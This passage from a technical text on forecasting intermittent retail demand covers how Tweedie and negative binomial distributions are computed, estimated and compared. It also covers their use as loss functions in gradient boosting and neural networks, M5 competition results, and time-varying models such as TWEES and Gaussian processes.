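Numerical integration can recover the Tweedie density from its characteristic function. Dunn and Smyth developed this method in a second paper, *Evaluation of Tweedie exponential dispersion model densities by Fourier inversion*. The integrand oscillates, so the integration needs special techniques to converge quickly. They found that inversion and the series work well for different parameter values.

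The saddlepoint approximation avoids both the sum and the integral:

f(y) ≈ (2πφy^ρ)^(−1/2) exp(−d/(2φ))

Here d is the deviance, which measures the distance between y and μ and is zero when they are equal. The approximation is good when φ is small, but φ is rarely small for sparse demand. In the running example, with ρ = 1.5, the approximation is 32% too high at 2 units and 11% too high at 9. It is undefined at y = 0, because y^ρ is then zero.

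A common fix is to add a small constant to y in the variance term. Dunn and Smyth tried this on their apple-root data, which contain many zeros, and found that varying the constant between 0 and 1/6 could move the estimate of ρ from near 0 to nearly 2. The approximation is therefore unsuitable for estimating ρ from data with many exact zeros.

### Estimating the power

Dunn and Smyth estimate ρ by profile likelihood, whereas many earlier analysts chose a value in advance. For each value of ρ on a grid, they fit the means by weighted least squares, which doesn't require φ, and then find the φ that maximizes the likelihood. The estimate is the ρ with the highest maximized likelihood. For the root data, the estimate is 1.41, with a 95% interval from 1.36 to 1.45.

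If ρ is held at 1.5 in the running example, maximum likelihood gives φ = 4.86, well above the moment estimate of 2.89. The variance becomes 25 and the probability of zero becomes 49%. As with the negative binomial, maximum likelihood gives a larger variance because this fits the empty weeks better. When a regression has many coefficients, the likelihood estimate of φ tends to be too low because the fitted means follow the data too closely. Dunn and Smyth correct this with an adjusted profile likelihood.

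Whole-number sales make ρ much harder to estimate because of the spurious peak near ρ = 1. Dunn and Smyth simulated 100 values with mean 2, φ = 1 and ρ = 1.5, and estimated ρ as 1.41. Rounding the values to one decimal place lowered the estimate to 1.3. When they rounded to whole numbers, the genuine peak disappeared and the likelihood kept rising as ρ fell towards 1.

This casts doubt on powers estimated by fitting the ordinary density to unit sales. In the Gaussian-process models of Damato and colleagues, most fitted powers were between 1 and 1.4, with a peak around 1.1. Their data were counts divided by the median positive demand, so the possible values were still evenly spaced. Some of these low powers may therefore reflect the rounding of the data rather than how customers order. Their later exponential-smoothing model restricts the power, ρ, to between 1.2 and 1.8. The lower limit is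 for numerical stability, and the upper limit keeps down the number of terms.

### A faster implementation

Fitting a time-series model means evaluating the density thousands of times for every product. Damato (2026) published an R package, tweedieDistr, in July, and Damato and colleagues described and timed it in their September paper. They compared it with Dunn's established tweedie package for dispersions from 0.2 to 7 and powers from 1.1 to 1.9. On average, tweedieDistr's density function was 15 times faster, its cumulative distribution function 300 times faster and its quantile function 600 times faster.

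Part of the gain comes from writing the functions in C++, and much of the rest from simpler algorithms:

| Function | tweedie | tweedieDistr |
|---|---|---|
| Density | mostly interpolation in stored tables, based on the saddlepoint approximation | the series, for all parameters |
| Cumulative | Fourier inversion | a sum of gamma probabilities, weighted by the Poisson probability of each number of orders |
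| Quantile | Brent's root-finding method | Newton's method, with bisection in about 4% of cases |

The cumulative sum uses the same e^(−37) limit as the density. The new package saves more time on quantiles, because each one requires several evaluations of the cumulative function. It also accepts a different power for each observation, whereas the old package needs a slow loop.

The speed-up depends on how many values a program requests at once. The averages above come from batches of 200 values for the density and cumulative functions and 10 for the quantiles. With 2,000 values at once, the density gain shrinks to between 1.5 and 20 times, depending on the parameters, while the other two gains grow. The new package covers only powers between 1 and 2, whereas the old one also handles the rest of the Tweedie family.

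Damato and colleagues checked accuracy by running both packages on the same inputs. The densities agreed to within machine precision. Differences in cumulative probabilities and quantiles were typically just as small, but the largest difference in a cumulative probability was about 0.05, enough to confuse a 99% quantile with a 94% one. In the few cases where the packages disagreed, random simulation results agreed with the new one. The old package's quantile function also sometimes stopped with an error when the power parameter was near 2.

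### Comparing the two likelihoods

A forecaster with both models fitted will want to know which one fits better. The usual tools are the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria,

AIC = 2k − 2ℓ and BIC = k ln n − 2ℓ,

where k is the number of estimated parameters and ℓ the maximised log-likelihood. Lower is better. Neither works directly here, because the negative binomial gives probabilities and the Tweedie gives densities, which depend on the unit of measurement.

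Dividing the demands in the running example by their positive median of 5 multiplies every positive density by five. With six positive weeks, the log-likelihood rises by 6 ln 5 = 9.7 and the AIC falls by 19, although the forecasts have not changed.

| Twelve-week series | Log-likelihood | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| Negative binomial | −25.5 | 55.1 |
| Tweedie density, sales in units | −25.0 | 54.0 |
| Tweedie density, sales divided by 5 | −15.3 | 34.7 |
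| Tweedie integrated over unit intervals | −24.5 | 53.0 |

The Tweedie rows use ρ = 1.5 and φ = 4.86 in the original units. Their parameter count is two because ρ was chosen in advance, and would be three if ρ were estimated.

Integrating the Tweedie density over unit intervals makes its AIC comparable with the negative binomial's. If F is the Tweedie's cumulative distribution function, the probability of y units is F(y + ½) − F(y − ½) for positive y, and the probability of zero is F(½). If the data are rescaled, the intervals must be rescaled by the same factor. Computed this way, the Tweedie's AIC is two points lower, far too small a difference to choose a distribution from twelve weeks of data.

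Integration also removes the infinite peak near ρ = 1, because a probability can't exceed 1 however narrow the density becomes. The likelihood then requires two values of F per observation instead of one density value, so the fast cumulative function makes it practical for fitting as well as for comparison.

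## The Tweedie loss in gradient boosting

Boosted-tree software can fit a Tweedie model without computing the infinite sum because it estimates only the mean. It minimises the Tweedie loss, the part of the negative log-likelihood that depends on the mean, and returns a predicted mean for each period instead of a distribution.

A decision tree splits observations into groups, called leaves, by variables such as price, weekday and recent sales, and assigns one number to each leaf. Gradient boosting adds up hundreds of these trees, fitting each new tree to the gradient of a loss function so that it corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

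### The loss and its gradient

For an observed value y and a forecast mean μ, the Tweedie loss is

L(μ; y) = μ^(2−ρ)/(2 − ρ) + yμ^(1−ρ)/(ρ − 1).

The term without y grows with μ and penalises high forecasts. The term with y shrinks as μ grows, so it penalises low forecasts, but only in periods with demand.

LightGBM is the boosted-tree library that most of the leading M5 teams used. According to LightGBM's *Parameters*, its Tweedie objective has a log link, which means that the trees add up to ln μ instead of μ, so each tree multiplies the forecast by some factor. The gradient of the loss with respect to ln μ is

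μ^(1−ρ)(μ − y).

The second derivative, (2 − ρ)μ^(2−ρ) + (ρ − 1)yμ^(1−ρ), is always positive, so the loss as a function of ln μ has no local minimum other than the global one. To update a leaf, the software divides the sum of the gradients by the sum of the second derivatives and subtracts the result from ln μ.

Suppose all twelve weeks of the running example fall into one leaf, with a current forecast of 1.5 units and ρ = 1.5. The gradients sum to −14.7 and the second derivatives to 22.0. A full step therefore raises ln μ by 0.67 and the forecast to 2.92, close to the sample mean of 3. In practice, a learning rate shrinks each step, and at LightGBM's default of 0.1, the first tree raises the forecast only to 1.60.

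### How the power weights slow and fast products

When a global model is trained on both slow-selling and fast-selling products, the power ρ determines how much each product influences the trees. A one-unit error produces a gradient of size μ^(1−ρ) with respect to ln μ. For the Poisson loss, which is the limit at ρ = 1, this factor is 1 for every product. For squared error with the same log link, the factor is μ, so it is 0.5 for a product with mean sales of 0.5 units a day and 50 for one with mean sales of 50.

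| Loss | Pull of a one-unit error, mean 0.5 | Pull of a one-unit error, mean 50 | Weight of a 10% error at mean 50, relative to mean 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.5 | 50 | 10,000 |
| Poisson | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Tweedie, ρ = 1.1 | 1.07 | 0.68 | 63 |
| Tweedie, ρ = 1.5 | 1.41 | 0.14 | 10 |
| Tweedie, ρ = 1.9 | 1.87 | 0.03 | 1.6 |

The last column compares errors of the same percentage. As in regression with a log link, each error's weight is the squared mean divided by the assumed variance. For the Tweedie loss, this weight is proportional to μ^(2−ρ). Under squared error, the fast product counts ten thousand times as much as the slow one, so a pattern that only slow products share has almost no effect on the trees. A Tweedie loss reduces the ratio to 10 with ρ = 1.5 and to 63 with ρ = 1.1, the latter much closer to the Poisson's 100.

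LightGBM's default objective, squared error, has no log link, so its trees add units to the forecast instead of multiplying it and can push it below zero. Switching to the Tweedie objective therefore changes both the link and the weights, and an improvement could come from either.

### The same target with different efficiency

If the true mean is m, the average gradient of the Tweedie loss at a forecast μ is μ^(1−ρ)(μ − m). This is negative when the forecast is below m, positive when it is above, and zero only at μ = m. The formula holds for any demand distribution with mean m, so the Tweedie loss is valid for whole-number sales even though the Tweedie density gives them probability zero.

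Squared error and the Poisson loss also have their minimum at the mean. With unlimited data and sufficiently flexible trees, all three losses would give the same forecast. With limited data, they differ in efficiency, the amount of data needed to reach a given accuracy.

Suppose a shop has 100 products that each sell 0.5 units a day and one that sells 50. A promotion raises demand for all of them by the same small percentage, and a model with a log link has to estimate that percentage. The estimate is most precise when each product is weighted in inverse proportion to the variance of its percentage error. The table shows how many times as much data each loss needs to match that precision.

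| Loss used for training | Variance proportional to μ^1.5 | Variance proportional to μ |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 10.8 | 2.0 |
| Poisson | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Tweedie, ρ = 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Tweedie, ρ = 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

If the variance grows as μ^1.5, squared error bases the estimate almost entirely on the one fast-selling product and makes little use of the rest of the data. If the variance is proportional to the mean, as in a negative binomial with *p* fixed, a Tweedie loss with ρ = 1.5 gives the slow-selling products too much weight and does worse than the Poisson loss. A power of 1.1 is a cautious choice here, because it does better than the Poisson loss in the first case and only slightly worse in the second.

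### Why the mean survives without the full density

The Tweedie loss leaves out both the dispersion φ and the factor A(y), which contains the infinite sum. Using the full density, the negative log-likelihood of a dataset is

(1/φ) Σ L(μ_t; y_t) − Σ ln A(y_t),

where the second sum covers only the periods with positive demand. Periods without demand fit the same formula, since the probability of zero is exp(−L(μ; 0)/φ).

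Suppose two sets of forecasts for the same data use the same φ and ρ. A(y) depends on y, φ and ρ but not on μ, so it cancels when we subtract one negative log-likelihood from the other. This leaves the difference between their total losses, divided by φ. Because φ is positive, the set with the lower loss has the higher likelihood. Minimising the loss therefore gives the same means as maximising the full likelihood, for any constant φ.

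The negative binomial loss doesn't allow this shortcut, because the gradient of its negative log-likelihood with respect to ln μ, with *r* fixed, is *r*(μ − y)/(μ + *r*). *r* therefore affects the weights, and the software needs a value for it. When Long and colleagues added this loss to LightGBM, they had to alternate between training the trees and re-estimating *r*. Training on national sales of the M5 products took 69 minutes with the negative binomial loss and 2 minutes with the Tweedie loss.

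The proof requires a fixed ρ because A(y) changes with the power, so comparing the loss at different powers is meaningless. If the forecast is constant at the sample mean m, the average loss is m^(2−ρ)/((ρ − 1)(2 − ρ)), which depends on the data only through m. For m = 3, it is lowest at ρ = 1.63, both for the twelve-week series and for a product that sells exactly three units every week. A forecaster should instead choose ρ using the full density or by comparing forecasts on new data with the same score, such as RMSSE.

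The loss also does not define a usable predictive distribution. Damato and colleagues point out that treating it as a negative log-likelihood amounts to setting both A(y) and φ to 1. For a mean of 3 and ρ = 1.5, the resulting function has a probability of 3.1% at zero and an exponentially falling density over positive amounts, which together total only 5.8%. Even when the function is rescaled to total 100%, its mean is 0.4 units and its 99% quantile is 3.3, although minimizing the loss correctly gives 3 as the best forecast of the mean.

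Restoring A(y) and leaving φ at 1 gives a proper Tweedie distribution with the right mean, but its variance is 5.2 instead of 15 and its 99% quantile is about 10 units instead of 17. The dispersion depends on the unit of measurement, so φ = 1 is far too low for demand measured in single units, though it would be nearly right for the same demand measured in cases of twelve.

### The M5 accuracy competition

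The best-known success of the Tweedie loss was in the M5 accuracy competition, which ran from March to June 2020. Teams forecast daily sales of each Walmart product in each store for 28 days. The organisers, Makridakis and colleagues, summed these forecasts to give 42,840 series at twelve levels, from single products in single stores to the whole company. They scored each series by its RMSSE and weighted the scores by recent revenue, giving every level the same total weight. The best benchmark was exponential smoothing of each product's sales in each store, and only 415 of the 5,507 teams beat it.

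YeonJun Im won with 220 LightGBM models trained on the Tweedie loss. Im trained separate models for each store, each product category within a store, and each department within a store. Half of the models were recursive, using their own earlier forecasts as if they were recent sales. Each final forecast was the plain average of six models' forecasts, and the overall error was 22.4% below the benchmark's.

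| Place | Entry | Loss | Overall error | Error for products in single stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Im: 220 LightGBM models | Tweedie | 0.520 | 0.884 |
| 2 | Anderer: 50 LightGBM models, adjusted to a neural network's forecasts of totals | custom, asymmetric | 0.528 | 0.907 |
| 3 | Jeon and Seong: 43 recurrent neural networks | Tweedie, modified | 0.536 | 0.875 |
| 4 | Miyahara: 40 LightGBM models | Tweedie | 0.536 | 0.886 |
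| 5 | Lahoud: 7 LightGBM models | Poisson | 0.536 | 0.897 |

Three of the top five entries used a Tweedie loss, and those three had the lowest errors of the five for products in single stores. But the entries differed in much more than their loss functions. For example, Anderer's trees did not use past sales as inputs, and Lahoud rescaled the forecasts after training.

The overall ranking is also weak evidence about intermittent demand. Only a twelfth of the score came from products in single stores, the level with the most zeros. On average, the top 50 teams beat the benchmark by 40% on total company sales but by only 3% at the three levels of individual products. Im's entry ranked 11th among the top 50 for products in single stores.

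In *Forecasting with trees* (2021), Januschowski, Wang and colleagues count the Tweedie loss among several reasons why trees did so well. They say it was designed for data with many zeros and report that contestants found it particularly effective. They also stress that LightGBM trains quickly, works well with its default settings and does not require rescaled inputs. The leading teams left its code unchanged and spent their time on explanatory variables, tuning and averaging. One entry with hardly any work on its explanatory variables still came 59th.

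The scoring rule may also have favoured the Tweedie loss. The denominator of RMSSE is about twice the variance of a series if sales vary independently around a constant mean. If that variance is φμ^ρ, dividing by it weights a percentage error in proportion to μ^(2−ρ)/φ, as the full Tweedie likelihood does. The match is rough because the competition also took square roots, weighted by revenue and scored totals. Still, the Tweedie loss was probably closer to the competition's measure than plain squared error, which the fastest sellers dominate.

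### Jeon and Seong's recurrent network

The Tweedie loss also works outside tree models. Yunho Jeon and Sihyeon Seong took third place with a model based on DeepAR, a recurrent neural network that processes a series one period at a time and carries information forward from earlier periods. According to Januschowski and colleagues, no deep-learning library for forecasting offered the Tweedie loss at the time, so Jeon and Seong implemented it themselves.

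Jeon and Seong also changed the training procedure. A recurrent network usually receives the actual sales of earlier days during training, but when it forecasts several weeks ahead it has only its own predictions. Makridakis and colleagues report that Jeon and Seong trained on sampled predictions instead of actual values. This probably made the networks less sensitive to their own earlier errors. The inputs included about 100 variables, such as prices, events and periods without sales. Jeon and Seong selected their 43 networks using the last fourteen 28-day periods of the training data.

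Jeon and Seong's entry had the lowest error of the top 50 for individual products, both nationally and by state. When the organisers ranked the teams on every series without revenue weights, it was the only one of the five prize-winners whose average rank was not significantly worse than the best team's. Most of those series are sparse, so this ranking is better evidence of performance on intermittent demand than the overall score is. It doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because Jeon and Seong changed more than the loss.

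### Choosing the power

Makridakis and colleagues do not give the Tweedie power in their description of the winning entry. Nasios and Vogklis (2023), in *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting*, give one for their entry, which came 21st. Their parameter tables list ρ = 1.1 for all eleven LightGBM models, although they write in the text that they used the default of 1.5. If the tables are right, their loss weighted slow-selling and fast-selling products almost as the Poisson loss does.

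The default matters because many users never change it. PyTorch Forecasting's *TweedieLoss* also defaults to a power of 1.5, so the loss that Jeon and Seong had to write themselves is now available in a standard neural-network library. H2O, another machine-learning library, sets the power to 0 by default for its linear and additive models, according to its page *tweedie_variance_power*. A Tweedie with power 0 is a Gaussian, so a user who selects the Tweedie family there without changing the power gets the Gaussian assumption they were probably trying to avoid.

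### Comparisons on the same features

Isolating the effect of the loss requires changing it while keeping the model, the inputs and everything else the same. Few published demand-forecasting experiments do this, and their results are mixed.

Long and colleagues come closest. They trained LightGBM on the previous 100 days of sales from an Indonesian online shop, using default settings and several loss functions. They used the models to forecast totals for groups of near-identical products, such as all versions of one phone, and then divided each total among the products by their historical shares. Around each product's forecast they built a negative binomial, using the product's historical variance. The table gives the average loss at the 10% and 90% quantiles.

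| Class of product group | Squared error | Poisson | Tweedie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 0.2144 | 0.2160 | 0.2152 |
| Erratic | 0.2280 | 0.2293 | 0.2272 |
| Lumpy | 0.2143 | 0.2143 | 0.2149 |
| Intermittent | 0.1798 | 0.1826 | 0.1796 |

No two losses differ by more than 2% in any class. A linear regression on the same 100 days, fitted by squared error, beat all three in every class, so the type of model mattered more than the loss. On the Favorita data, from a chain of grocery stores, the Tweedie loss did about 1% better than the Poisson loss. The experiment may understate the differences, because grouping removes many zeros and all the models use the same historical variance. It also evaluates quantile forecasts, whereas these losses are designed to estimate the mean.

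*High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (Birr, Huelden and colleagues, 2026) compared squared error and the Tweedie loss in LightGBM for the fashion retailer Zalando. Both models trained with the same features on 50 weeks of simulated sales and forecast the next week. The Tweedie model's sales error was 1.8% lower, but its error in total sales value was slightly higher. The Tweedie model overestimated the median price sensitivity by 8%, while the squared-error model underestimated it by 9%.

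The difference was larger when a pricing algorithm used the forecasts to choose discounts. With the squared-error model, the algorithm predicted 107% of the revenue that perfect forecasts would have brought, but achieved 89%. With the Tweedie model, it predicted 92% and achieved 91%. An algorithm that searches for the most profitable discount tends to pick discounts for which the forecast is too high, so a model with fewer large overestimates makes the algorithm's revenue predictions more reliable. However, long-term profit, which the algorithm was maximising, was practically the same with both models, and short-term profit was slightly lower with the Tweedie model. Birr and colleagues prefer the Tweedie loss because its predictions were more realistic. They also report that suitable losses had the biggest impact in their tests on real sales, but their table of those results includes only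 the losses they chose.

Other comparisons are harder to interpret. *How Much Can A Retailer Sell?* (2020) reports much better results from the Tweedie loss than from squared error for shops on Tmall, a Chinese online marketplace. However, its models forecast the logarithm of sales, so both losses were used to estimate the mean of log sales, which is not the log of mean sales. *Identifying and Overcoming Transformation Bias in Forecasting Models* (2022) tried Tweedie powers from 1.1 to 1.9 in XGBoost, another boosted-tree library, to forecast device sales. In only a few regions did the Tweedie models beat the existing method, which corrected its forecasts for bias. The squared-error models sometimes produced negative forecasts that had to be set to zero, which a log link would have prevented.

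Nasios and Vogklis trained two similar kinds of neural network for M5, one on squared error and one on the Tweedie loss. The first had an average validation error of 0.679 and the second 0.667. The networks also differed in software, length of training data and number of models averaged, any of which could explain such a small gap.

### One dispersion for every product

Ziel objects that the Tweedie objective in LightGBM assumes the same dispersion φ for every product, store and day, which he calls "rather unrealistic". The steady seller and the product that a caterer occasionally buys get the same φ, whether or not their means are equal.

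The objection has limited force for forecasts of the mean. The average gradient is zero at the true mean whatever each product's dispersion is, so a wrong φ does not bias the target. It makes the estimate less efficient, because the best weights are proportional to μ^(2−ρ)/φ. If half the products have a dispersion of 2 and the other half 4, equal weights need about 1.1 times as much data as the best weights to reach the same precision. With dispersions of 1 and 9, they need 2.8 times as much. LightGBM accepts a weight for each observation, so a forecaster who has estimated the dispersions can correct for this.

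The objection is much stronger for quantiles. With mean 3 and ρ = 1.5, the 99% quantile is about 10 units for a product with φ = 1 and 17 for one with φ = 2.89. A common dispersion gives both products the same quantile, so the shop overstocks the steady product, understocks the volatile one, or both.

### What the shortcut costs at high quantiles

Damato and colleagues measured how much forecasts worsen when the loss is used as if it were a likelihood. They trained their Gaussian-process model twice on each series, once with the full Tweedie density and once with A(y) and φ both set to 1. The table gives the scaled quantile losses, with the historical quantile for comparison.

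| Dataset | Median, full density | Median, shortcut | 99% quantile, full density | 99% quantile, shortcut | 99% quantile, historical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 | 1.79 | 1.80 | 1.16 | 1.37 | 1.25 |
| Online retail | 2.35 | 2.43 | 2.98 | 3.39 | 3.02 |
| Auto | 1.14 | 1.13 | 2.56 | 2.58 | 4.32 |
| Carparts | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 1.86 |
| RAF | 1.00 | 1.03 | 2.09 | 2.25 | 2.12 |

On M5, the shortcut hardly changed the loss at the median, but it raised the loss by 1% at the 80% level, 6% at the 95% level and 18% at the 99% level, where the loss rose from 1.16 to 1.37. On M5, online retail and RAF, the full density had a lower loss than the historical 99% quantile, while the shortcut had a higher one. On Auto and Carparts, where the series are shortest, the shortcut made almost no difference.

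Damato and colleagues attribute the poorer high quantiles to shorter tails. Fixing φ at 1 may also have changed the mean, because in a Gaussian process φ determines how closely the estimated mean follows the data instead of the smooth prior curve. In boosted trees without a penalty on leaf values, which is LightGBM's default, φ cancels when the software divides the gradients by the second derivatives. The figures therefore show that reading quantiles from the loss is risky, but the size of the effect could be different for trees.

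After training trees on the Tweedie loss, a forecaster can keep the predicted means and estimate the dispersion φ separately. For each product, the estimate is the average of (y − μ)²/μ^ρ over periods that the trees did not train on, since errors on the training data are usually too small. The quantiles then come from the Tweedie distribution with mean μ, power ρ and this φ. Similar products with short histories can share one φ, as they can share one *r*. Boosted trees that output every parameter of a distribution do not need this step.

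## Letting the forecast change over time

Demand for a product can double within a year or stop, so the parameters of a negative binomial or Tweedie distribution fitted only once will soon be wrong. The models below use one of these distributions for each period and add a rule that changes some of its parameters from one period to the next. They differ in which parameters change and in whether the forecast includes uncertainty about them.

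### Exponential smoothing of a negative binomial mean

The model of Snyder and colleagues, which *fable.intermittent* calls NEGBINES, updates the mean after every observation:

μ_t = w y_{t−1} + (1 − w) μ_{t−1}

Here μ_t is the mean forecast for week t, y_{t−1} is the previous week's sales, and the weight *w* lies between 0 and 1. The success probability *p* is constant over time, so the size *r* changes in proportion to the mean, with *r*_t = μ_t *p*/(1 − *p*).

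Take *p* = 0.2, which makes *r* a quarter of the mean, and *w* = 0.2. Suppose the forecast for the second week of the twelve-week series is 3 units. Sales in weeks 2, 3 and 4 were 0, 0 and 9, so the three updates are

- after week 2: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.40
- after week 3: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 2.40 = 1.92
- after week 4: 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 1.92 = 3.34

| Forecast for | Mean | *r* | Zero mass | 99% quantile | Actual sales |
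|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 2 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 30% | 18 | 0 |
| Week 3 | 2.40 | 0.60 | 38% | 16 | 0 |
| Week 4 | 1.92 | 0.48 | 46% | 14 | 9 |
| Week 5 | 3.34 | 0.83 | 26% | 18 | 0 |

The two empty weeks lower the mean by 36% but the 99% quantile by only 22%, because the standard deviation is proportional to the square root of the mean when *p* is fixed.

We estimate *w*, *p* and the starting mean together by maximum likelihood. The likelihood of a series is the product of the model's one-week-ahead probabilities for each week's sales. For weeks 2 to 4, this is 0.299 × 0.381 × 0.0106, or 0.0012. A constant mean of 3 gives a higher likelihood, 0.0017, because smoothing had lowered the forecast just before the large week. If this happened throughout a series, the estimate of *w* would go to zero and the model would become static. This is common for sparse products. When Snyder and colleagues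 used the Akaike criterion to choose among nine models for each of 1,046 car parts, they selected one with a constant mean for about 60% of the parts.

The damped version of the model also pulls the mean towards a long-run level m:

μ_t = w y_{t−1} + v m + (1 − w − v) μ_{t−1}

Snyder and colleagues estimate the long-run level, while Damato and colleagues set it to the average of the training data. With *w* = 0.2, *v* = 0.1 and *m* = 3, the mean falls towards 1 unit but never below it over many consecutive weeks without demand, whereas in the undamped version it would fall towards zero.

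Harvey and Fernandes's method reaches almost the same recursion by Bayesian updating of its gamma distribution for the Poisson rate. After each week, it adds that week's sales to the gamma's shape and 1 to its inverse scale, then multiplies both by a discount factor, say 0.8. Discounting leaves the gamma's mean unchanged but widens the distribution, because the rate may have changed. If the shape is 12 and the inverse scale 4, the mean is 3. A week with 9 sales changes them to 21 and 5, and discounting reduces them to 16.8 and 4, so the new mean is 4.2. Exponential smoothing with *w* = 0.2 gives the same number. The forecast for the coming week is negative binomial, but its variance is only 1.25 times its mean, since the discount factor also determines *p*. The version in *fable.intermittent* discounts the old values before adding the new ones. Its variance then settles at (1 + *w*) times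 the mean, which is always less than twice the mean. This helps explain why Damato and colleagues found that it often behaves like a Poisson.

The package also applies the idea to a negative binomial with a constant *r*, using a beta distribution for *p*. The forecast for next week is then the beta-negative binomial described earlier, which has a power-law tail.

### TWEES: a second recursion for the zeros

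Damato and colleagues also developed TWEES, an exponential smoothing model with a Tweedie distribution. One recursion moves the mean, exactly as in the damped model above. Another moves the probability of demand, π_t. It has the same form but smooths an indicator o_t, which is 1 in weeks with sales and 0 in the others:

π_t = w′ o_{t−1} + v′ π̄ + (1 − w′ − v′) π_{t−1}

Here π̄ is the share of past weeks with sales, and *w*′ and *v*′ are separate weights. The power ρ is constant, so only the dispersion φ remains to be set. The Tweedie's zero mass is e^(−λ), where λ = μ^(2−ρ)/(φ(2 − ρ)) is the expected number of orders. Setting it equal to 1 − π_t and solving for φ gives

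φ_t = μ_t^(2−ρ) / [(2 − ρ)(−ln(1 − π_t))].

If the mean is 3, ρ is 1.5 and the probability of demand is one half, the expected number of orders is −ln 0.5 = 0.69, so φ is 1.73/(0.5 × 0.69) = 5.0. The variance is φ × 3^1.5 = 26.

With a single recursion for the mean and a constant φ, the mean forecast determines the probability of a week with no demand, so every forecast of 3 units has the same probability of one. TWEES can distinguish between reasons for a change in demand. The table shows three ways to double the mean in the earlier example with ρ = 1.5.

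| | Start | Constant φ | TWEES, twice as many orders | TWEES, orders twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Probability of demand | 70% | 82% | 91% | 70% |
| φ | 2.89 | 2.89 | 2.04 | 4.08 |
| Orders per week | 1.2 | 1.70 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Mean order size | 2.5 | 3.54 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Variance | 15 | 42 | 30 | 60 |

The third column shows a shop that gains more customers of the same kind. A Tweedie with constant φ and ρ cannot represent this change. The variance in that column, 30, equals that of a negative binomial with *p* fixed. Damato and colleagues report that a version with only one recursion produced worse forecasts in preliminary experiments.

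Because ρ is constant over time, the relative variability of order sizes never changes, and the mean and the probability of demand together determine the variance. TWEES restricts ρ to between 1.2 and 1.8, so with a mean of 3 and no demand in half the weeks, the variance can lie between 16 and 65. The twelve-week series has a variance of 15, just below this range.

The separate weights can also produce odd forecasts after a quiet spell. Suppose *w* is 0.1, *w*′ is 0.2 and neither recursion is damped. Ten weeks without sales lower the mean from 3 to 1.05 and the probability of demand from 50% to 5.4%. The average sale in a week with sales, which is the mean divided by this probability, rises from 6 units to 19 even though nothing was sold. Snyder and colleagues avoided this in their hurdle model by using the same weights for both recursions, so the mean and the probability shrink together.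 Damping also limits the effect.

TWEES has seven parameters to estimate (ρ, two starting values and four weights), while NEGBINES has four. In one test on automotive parts, Damato and colleagues had only 12 monthly observations per series, which is not much data for estimating seven parameters. Each evaluation of the TWEES likelihood also needs the full Tweedie density, because φ changes every week.

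Rounding any Tweedie forecast to whole units adds some zeros. In the example with a mean of 3 and no demand in half the weeks, the share of zeros rises from 50% to 54%.

### A smooth random function

Exponential smoothing gives a single estimate of next week's mean demand and ignores the uncertainty in that estimate. The Gaussian-process models of Damato and colleagues instead use a probability distribution over how mean demand may have changed.

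A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions of time, written f(t) here. The function's values at any set of weeks have a joint Gaussian distribution, and the correlation between two weeks depends on how far apart they are:

correlation = exp(−(t − t′)² / (2ℓ²))

The length-scale ℓ controls how quickly the function changes. If ℓ is 8 weeks, the correlation between two values is 0.88 when they are 4 weeks apart, 0.61 at 8 weeks, and 0.01 at 24 weeks. Two other parameters set the function's average level and the size of its swings.

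A Gaussian function can be negative, so both models pass it through the softplus function, ln(1 + e^x). Softplus turns −3 into 0.05, 0 into 0.69 and 3 into 3.05, so it hardly changes larger positive values. The result becomes one parameter of the distribution:

- in NegBinGP, *r*_t = softplus(f(t)), and *p* is constant for the series
- in TweedieGP, μ_t = softplus(f(t)), and φ and ρ are constant for the series

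NegBinGP's variance is therefore proportional to its mean, as in NEGBINES. TweedieGP resembles a version of TWEES without the second recursion, because the same function controls both the probability of a zero and the size of the positive amounts.

Fitting starts from the distribution over functions and uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to functions that make the observed sales more probable. The updated distribution would have an exact formula with a Gaussian likelihood but does not with a negative binomial or Tweedie, so Damato and colleagues approximate it by a Gaussian whose mean and covariance they tune numerically. The approximation also reduces computing time, which grows only linearly beyond 200 observations, whereas an exact Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of observations.

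To forecast, the software draws a function from the updated distribution, extends it into the future, and draws a demand for each coming week from the negative binomial or Tweedie. Damato and colleagues repeat this 50,000 times. Because the function differs between draws, uncertainty about it widens the forecast. The total variance is the average variance of demand given the function, plus the variance of mean demand across functions.

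Suppose NegBinGP has *p* = 0.2 and next week's mean is equally likely to be 1.5 or 4.5. The average of the two variances is 15, the same as for a known mean of 3, and uncertainty about the mean adds 1.5² = 2.25. The zero mass rises from 30% to 36% and the 99% quantile from 18 to 19. These changes are small for a single week, given that the mean could be off by half. But an error in the mean lasts for several weeks, so it matters more when forecasting total demand over that period.

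A few length-scales beyond the last observation, recent sales no longer influence the forecast. The function returns to its average level, with its full range of variation around it. Undamped exponential smoothing would instead carry the latest mean forward indefinitely.

### Distribution heads

A neural network can move every parameter at once. Its last layer, the distribution head, turns the network's internal numbers into the parameters of a chosen distribution. The layer first computes one weighted sum per parameter. This raw value can be any number, so a second step maps it into the permitted range. Damato and colleagues use softplus for parameters that must be positive and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), for those between 0 and 1:

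| Head | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Negative binomial | *r* = softplus, *p* = sigmoid |
| Hurdle-shifted negative binomial | π = sigmoid, *r* = softplus, *p* = sigmoid |
| Tweedie | μ = softplus, φ = softplus, ρ = 1 + sigmoid |

In the running example, raw values of 0.11 and −1.39 give a negative binomial distribution with *r* = 0.75 and *p* = 0.2. Raw values of 2.95, 2.83 and 0 give a Tweedie distribution with mean 3, φ = 2.89 and ρ = 1.5.

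Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of sales, summed over many products and periods. All products share the same weights, so a product with a short history benefits from patterns in the others. Because φ and ρ vary, a network with a Tweedie head needs the full density and cannot use the Tweedie loss. Boosted trees can output the same raw values. Damato and colleagues trained a LightGBM model this way, with the number of periods ahead as an input, so one model covers every horizon.

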